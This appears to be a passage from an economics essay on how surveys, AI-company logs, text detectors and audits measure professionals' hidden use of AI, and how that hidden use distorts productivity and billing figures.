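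Allen doubts that AI use unknown to management still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives report so much use. That argument is reasonable, but the executives may be exaggerating. When ChatGPT was new, firms worried about security and had a reason to play down their use of AI. Now senior leaders face pressure to show that they are using it to become more efficient. Workers' answers can also be biased in either direction.

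The person who answers a survey for a firm may also not know whether anyone there uses AI. About one in ten respondents to the Census business survey ticked "do not know" in late 2025. That figure excludes managers who wrongly believe that nobody uses AI, because they answer "no".

The wording of a survey question can affect measured AI use as much as respondents' honesty does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% said yes. When it asked about AI used in any business function, the share rose to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*. A law firm that used ChatGPT only for its newsletter could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, so the 24.6% is the last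 figure under the old wording.

Ramp's index doesn't rely on people to report their own AI use, but it misses free tools and AI features inside other software. It also misses an analyst who pays for her own account, as she probably would if she wanted to hide her AI use from her employer. But it counts firms that pay for a subscription nobody uses.

These shares don't measure how much work AI does, because someone who asks a chatbot for one synonym and someone who has it draft every memo both count as users. In the worker survey that Allen cites, 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that the executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

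### What AI companies can see

An AI company's logs can record a lawyer's use of AI even if she hides it from her clients. Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use its model Claude. The June 2026 report classified about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations as personal, and the rest as work or coursework (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic usually can't tell what job a user has, so it matches each task to the occupation that normally performs it. If a shop owner has Claude check a lease, that could count as legal work. *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Chin and Richmond, 2026), suggests that such mismatches are common. It draws on an analysis of more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users who had stated their occupation. About 17% of the messages concerned tasks associated with another occupation, and 62% concerned tasks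 common to many jobs, such as writing emails. Only 22% clearly belonged to the user's own occupation.

OpenAI's regular figures leave out much professional work. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but covers only accounts that individuals manage. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which often does larger tasks than a single chat message does. By May 2026, 80.6% of the individual Codex users OpenAI sampled had made at least one request that would have taken a person more than half an hour.

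The share of ChatGPT messages about work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other messages continued in line with past trends. The smaller share does not necessarily mean that people used ChatGPT less for work. If the total number of messages had tripled over the same year, work messages would have increased by about 70%.

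OpenAI (2026) also excludes people who have opted out of having their conversations used to train models. Professionals with confidential files are among those most likely to opt out. The data therefore include careless lawyers but miss those who opt out or use a company account to protect their clients' secrets.

AI companies have a commercial reason to choose measures that make AI look useful and widely used. Even a complete and impartial log of AI use couldn't show whether the user told the client about the AI or sent the client anything it wrote.

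AI-text detectors work on text from any company's model, but researchers need access to the text. A detector flagged 36% of abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research in the first half of 2025 and 9% of articles in American newspapers that summer. Fourie's detector flagged about 8% of economics papers issued since 2023. Most legal memos, consulting reports and medical notes are private, so no comparable figures exist for them. Authors who want to hide AI use can also edit the text until a detector no longer flags it. Companies that sell detectors benefit from finding a lot of AI text.

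### Correcting a detector's count

A detector's count needs correcting in both directions, because it misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text. If researchers know both error rates, they can estimate the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. In an invented example, a detector with a detection rate of 80% flags 12% of all reports and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The true share of AI-written reports is then (12 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 13.9%.

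Suppose AI wrote 139 of 1,000 reports. The detector catches about 111 of them and wrongly flags about nine of the 861 written by people, for about 120 flags in all. If 2% of the reports disclose AI use, and AI really wrote all of those, then 20 of the 139 AI-written reports disclose it, or about one in seven.

The answer depends heavily on the detection rate. If the detector catches only 40% of AI-written reports, the true share is 28% and only one user in 14 discloses. A false positive rate of 5% instead of 1% would lower the estimate of the true share to about 9%, and would mean that about one user in five discloses.

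Researchers can't measure the detection rate using texts from before ChatGPT, and they have no archive of real reports whose authors are all known to have used AI and then edited the result. A test on unedited chatbot text would probably overstate the detection rate, and researchers who relied on it would underestimate hidden use.

### Estimating total use from two lists

Researchers could try to estimate how many authors use AI the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Biologists mark some fish, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks. If they mark 100 fish and a tenth of the next catch is marked, the lake probably holds about 1,000. In the AI estimate, authors who disclose their use would be the marked fish, and papers flagged for AI use would be the next catch.

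Suppose 200 papers disclose AI use, a detector flags 160, and 20 papers are on both lists. One in eight flagged papers therefore discloses AI use. If the same proportion holds for all papers written with AI, total use is eight times disclosed use, or 1,600 papers. In Fourie's study, about one in eight flagged economics papers disclosed AI use too, but multiplying disclosed use by eight there would require the same assumption.

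That would be a mistake for several reasons. First, some flags are false. If people wrote 40 of the 160 flagged papers without AI, only 120 flags are correct, and the estimate should be 200 × 120 / 20, or 1,200. If a detector flagged papers at random, the estimate would equal the total number of papers, however few were written with AI, because disclosures would be as common among flagged papers as among all papers.

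The method also assumes that authors who disclose AI use are as likely to be flagged as those who hide it, but those who hide it have more reason to remove the signs. Suppose 1,600 authors used AI and 200 disclosed it. The detector flags 20% of those who disclosed (40 papers) but only 5% of the other 1,400 (70 papers), who edited more carefully, for a total of 110. The estimate is then 200 × 110 / 40, or 550 AI users, about a third of the true number.

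The estimate can also be far too high if the two lists capture different uses of AI. Suppose 500 economists used AI only for code, and 100 of them disclosed it. Another 500 used it only for prose, and ten of them disclosed it. The detector flags nobody in the first group and half of the second, including five of the ten who disclosed. With 110 disclosures, 250 flags and five economists on both lists, the estimate is 5,500 users when there are really 1,000.

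Researchers can solve this last problem by counting only the ten authors who disclosed using AI for prose. The estimate is then 10 × 250 / 5, or 500, which is the correct number of prose users. This works only if authors say what they used AI for, and it still wouldn't show how many economists used AI for code.

### Where the saved hours go

Hidden AI use can also distort measures of labour productivity, which is output divided by hours worked. In the billing example, a lawyer who charges $400 an hour needs ten hours to write a memo by hand and four with AI. Whether the six hours saved appear in the figures depends on who gets that time.

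| What the firm does | Revenue | Revenue per hour billed | Revenue per hour of paid work | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the memo by hand | $4,000 | $400 | $400 | Nobody |
| Bills ten hours and pays the lawyer for ten, but she works four | $4,000 | $400 | $400 | The lawyer, in free time |
| Bills ten hours and pays the lawyer for four | $4,000 | $400 | $1,000 | The firm, in profit |
| Bills four hours and pays the lawyer for four | $1,600 | $400 | $400 | The client, in a lower bill |
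| Charges a fixed fee and sells two and a half memos in ten hours | $10,000 | None billed | $1,000 | The firm, in profit |

If the bill stays at ten hours and $4,000, revenue per billed hour stays at $400 and the gain becomes either free time or profit. National statisticians get hours from surveys of employers and households, not from invoices. Those surveys could show that a firm had paid for only four hours of work, but they would not show six hours of hidden free time, because both the lawyer and her employer would report ten hours.

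An honest hourly bill can also hide the productivity gain. If a lawyer uses AI to write a memo in 60% fewer hours and bills only for those hours at the usual rate, the client pays 60% less. Statisticians have to work out whether that drop reflects a change in price or in output. If they track the price of a memo, they see that it fell by 60% while the firm still produced one memo, so output per hour rose to 2.5 times its previous level. If they track the lawyer's hourly rate, they see no change in price and conclude that the firm produced 60% less in 60% fewer hours, with no gain in productivity.

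Economists have raised a similar measurement problem with AI in general. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that GDP statistics can miss time savings and better quality.

As a rough calculation, suppose a tenth of all working hours are in jobs where AI saves 20% of the time, and workers take the whole saving as hidden free time. People then work 2% fewer hours than they report, and true productivity is about 2% higher than the official figure. That gap is less than one year's growth at the recent American rate of 2.8%, which Imas (2026) cites in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* If those workers later disclosed the saving and took on more work, the statistics would show a jump in productivity years after the real improvement.

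A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Imas summarises, found what we would expect if workers hid the time AI saved them. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. At firms that provided a chatbot and training, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, AI had no measurable effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours, and they could rule out average effects above 2%.

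But the study doesn't show that workers hid anything. Some took on new tasks, which could have filled the time they saved. Others may have saved less time than they thought. In an experiment by the research group METR, also summarised by Imas, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025 but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the experiment shows that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

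Finance chiefs may also misjudge AI's effect on productivity. In a survey of almost 750, they perceived productivity gains well above those implied by revenue. The researchers think the revenue will probably come later. By March 2026, Imas saw signs of gains from AI in aggregate American statistics, after earlier finding none.

### Studies of jobs, prices and dependence on AI

Researchers often study how AI affects work by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Hidden use makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 workers use AI and get 20% more done, but half of those 60 deny using it in a survey. The survey results would show 30 users and 70 non-users, although 30 of the 70 also use AI. The admitted users would seem about 10% more productive than the rest, which is half the true difference.

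The Danish researchers also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, and again found no difference in employment or total pay. Hidden use is less likely to distort this comparison, because employers have little reason to hide that they encourage AI. It is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the researchers found no effect.

Employers' accounts of how AI affects jobs are harder to trust. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. A manager who doesn't know that her analysts use AI can't tell that it is why she doesn't need to replace one who left. Still, firms that had cut many jobs because of AI would presumably know it, so the figure is decent evidence against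 large cuts at that time.

AI can also move work between occupations without anyone recording it. If a salesperson analyses customer data with ChatGPT, the company may need fewer hours from its analyst, but neither job title changes. The messages Chin and Richmond studied suggest that such shifts may be common. However, Axios' *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026) points out that the researchers couldn't tell whether AI had brought people new tasks or helped with ones they already had.

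Experiments are more useful than national statistics to clients who want to know what a memo should cost. A survey can show that most law firms use AI, but not how many hours it saved on a particular job. In one experiment that Fruits and Stout describe, law students with AI completed complex legal assignments 50% to 130% faster. At those speeds, a ten-hour memo would take between 4.3 and 6.7 hours and cost roughly $1,700 to $2,700 at $400 an hour. A client could use this range in negotiations even if the firm refused to discuss AI. The firm could fairly reply that students doing set assignments don't have to interview witnesses or answer for the result.

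To judge how much a profession depends on AI, regulators would need to know what work would stop if a popular model became unavailable, or how many firms would repeat the same error if it gave bad advice. Counts of users don't show either. Ramp's figures show which suppliers businesses pay, and FRED Blog reports that Anthropic has become the most widely paid-for of those it tracks. But a law firm that pays for no AI may still depend on it if its lawyers use private accounts, and its managers may not have planned for an outage.

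### Making honesty cheaper

In the economic model of silence, professionals are better off hiding their AI use when they would lose more by disclosing it than they would lose, on average, from the risk of exposure. A remedy can therefore encourage disclosure by reducing the losses that follow it, or by making exposure more likely or more damaging. Other remedies don't change this incentive but give researchers better figures on AI use.

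AI entries in bills would distinguish a memo that a lawyer wrote from one that AI drafted and she corrected, which standard billing codes don't do. But the entries alone wouldn't reduce the revenue a firm loses by billing honestly, because a firm with idle lawyers still loses $2,400 if it bills four hours instead of ten.

A firm would have less to gain from padding its bill if the client agreed in advance to let it keep half of whatever AI saves. An honest firm would then charge $1,600 for its time plus a $1,200 bonus, so padding would bring in only another $1,200. If exposure costs the firm $5,000, padding is profitable on average only when the chance of exposure is below 24%, compared with 48% without the bonus.

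But the bonus gives firms a new reason to exaggerate the time AI saves. A firm that falsely claims the memo would have taken 14 hours by hand can report a saving of ten hours and charge $3,600. To check the claim, the client would need its own estimate of how long such work takes, perhaps from old bills. Recording every use of AI also takes time, especially now that word processors have it built in. Detailed entries could also reveal a lawyer's strategy if an opponent later sees the bill.

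Disclosing AI use gets harder the longer someone has hidden it. An analyst who has hidden her use of ChatGPT for two years can't easily start disclosing it, because her manager will ask about the earlier work. If the firm offers an amnesty for past use that staff report by a certain date, she can admit it safely, and the firm learns which old reports may need checking.

But the amnesty does nothing about the ratchet effect unless the firm also promises not to raise her targets for a while, and she believes the promise. The firm also can't waive its clients' claims, and they may still want refunds. An amnesty works best if nobody expects another, because people who expect one can hide their AI use now and disclose it later.

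### Making exposure more likely

Provenance records show how a document was produced. They can include a history of edits, a machine-readable mark in AI text, or a log of what the author asked a chatbot to do. Hiding AI use becomes much riskier if software creates the record automatically and the client can see it. But people with something to hide won't keep an optional record, and marks in the text may not survive retyping.

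Workers have good reason to object if the records go to their managers. A full history of edits and prompts shows when somebody took a break, how often she changed her mind and which questions she was embarrassed to ask a colleague. The records could also make people avoid helpful AI, as Almog's freelancers did when an evaluator could see how often they relied on it.

Random audits make exposure possible even when the work contains no obvious error. Suppose a client audits 5% of its legal bills, and an audit detects padding half the time. A padded bill then has a 2.5% chance of being exposed. A firm that gains $2,400 by padding would be deterred only if exposure cost it more than $96,000. Losing a large client could easily cost that much, but refunding the fee for one memo would not.

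If each audit takes three hours at $400 an hour, checking one bill in 20 adds an average of $60 per memo. A big company might find that worthwhile. A person getting divorced has only one lawyer and one case, so a regulator or bar association would have to do the auditing.

Audits would also give a better estimate of hidden use than court cases do. If auditors picked 200 legal matters at random and found undisclosed AI use in 60, the true share would probably be between 24% and 36%, plus whatever they missed. They would miss a fair amount, because a lawyer can put an AI's analysis into her own words and keep no record.

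Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Auditors would have to read legal advice, medical notes or a company's plans, and the client or patient may object more strongly to that than to the use of AI. Binding auditors to the professional's duty of secrecy could reduce the risk. Auditing only timesheets and AI records would expose less of the work, but it would make the auditors easier to fool.

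### Measuring use without a confession to the client

Anonymous surveys may make professionals more honest with researchers about using AI. That is enough to improve the statistics, even if professionals have no new reason to tell their clients. Ling, Kale and Imas asked students about a friend's use instead, which avoids a personal admission but adds some guesswork to the answers.

The coin-flip method avoids the guesswork but needs many more respondents. Suppose 30% of 1,000 lawyers hide their AI use. If all 1,000 answered a direct question honestly, the estimate would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. With the coin flip, the margin would be about six points, because half the answers depend only on the coin. Researchers would need more than four times as many lawyers to get the same precision.

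EIG (2026), a report from an American think tank, points to several proposals for improving federal data on AI at work. One useful change would be to ask workers and their employers the same questions. Matching their answers could show how often workers use AI without their employer's knowledge, which separate surveys can't. But workers might not answer honestly if they suspected their employer would see the results.

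Usage data from AI companies don't depend on users admitting that they use AI. To protect privacy, OpenAI has software classify the messages so that people don't read them, and it publishes figures only for sufficiently large groups. It also adds small random errors to the statistics, a method called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out what a particular person did. These protections can hide small groups from researchers, such as the patent lawyers in one state.

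The most promising design combines usage logs with a survey. Anthropic has already surveyed about 9,700 Claude users about their jobs and expectations and linked their answers to samples of their sessions, using methods meant to protect their privacy. In a similar survey, researchers could ask users whether they had told their clients or employers about the AI, and compare the answers across kinds of work. Respondents would already be known to use AI, so unlike in an ordinary survey, they couldn't avoid the question by denying that they use it.

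The survey would first need a more representative sample. Only 12% of the respondents whose answers were linked to their chats were women, and about 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. People who hide their AI use may also refuse to take part once they learn that the company will make this link. An independent body could run the survey across several AI companies, but it would have to persuade these people that neither their employer nor a court could ever obtain the combined records.
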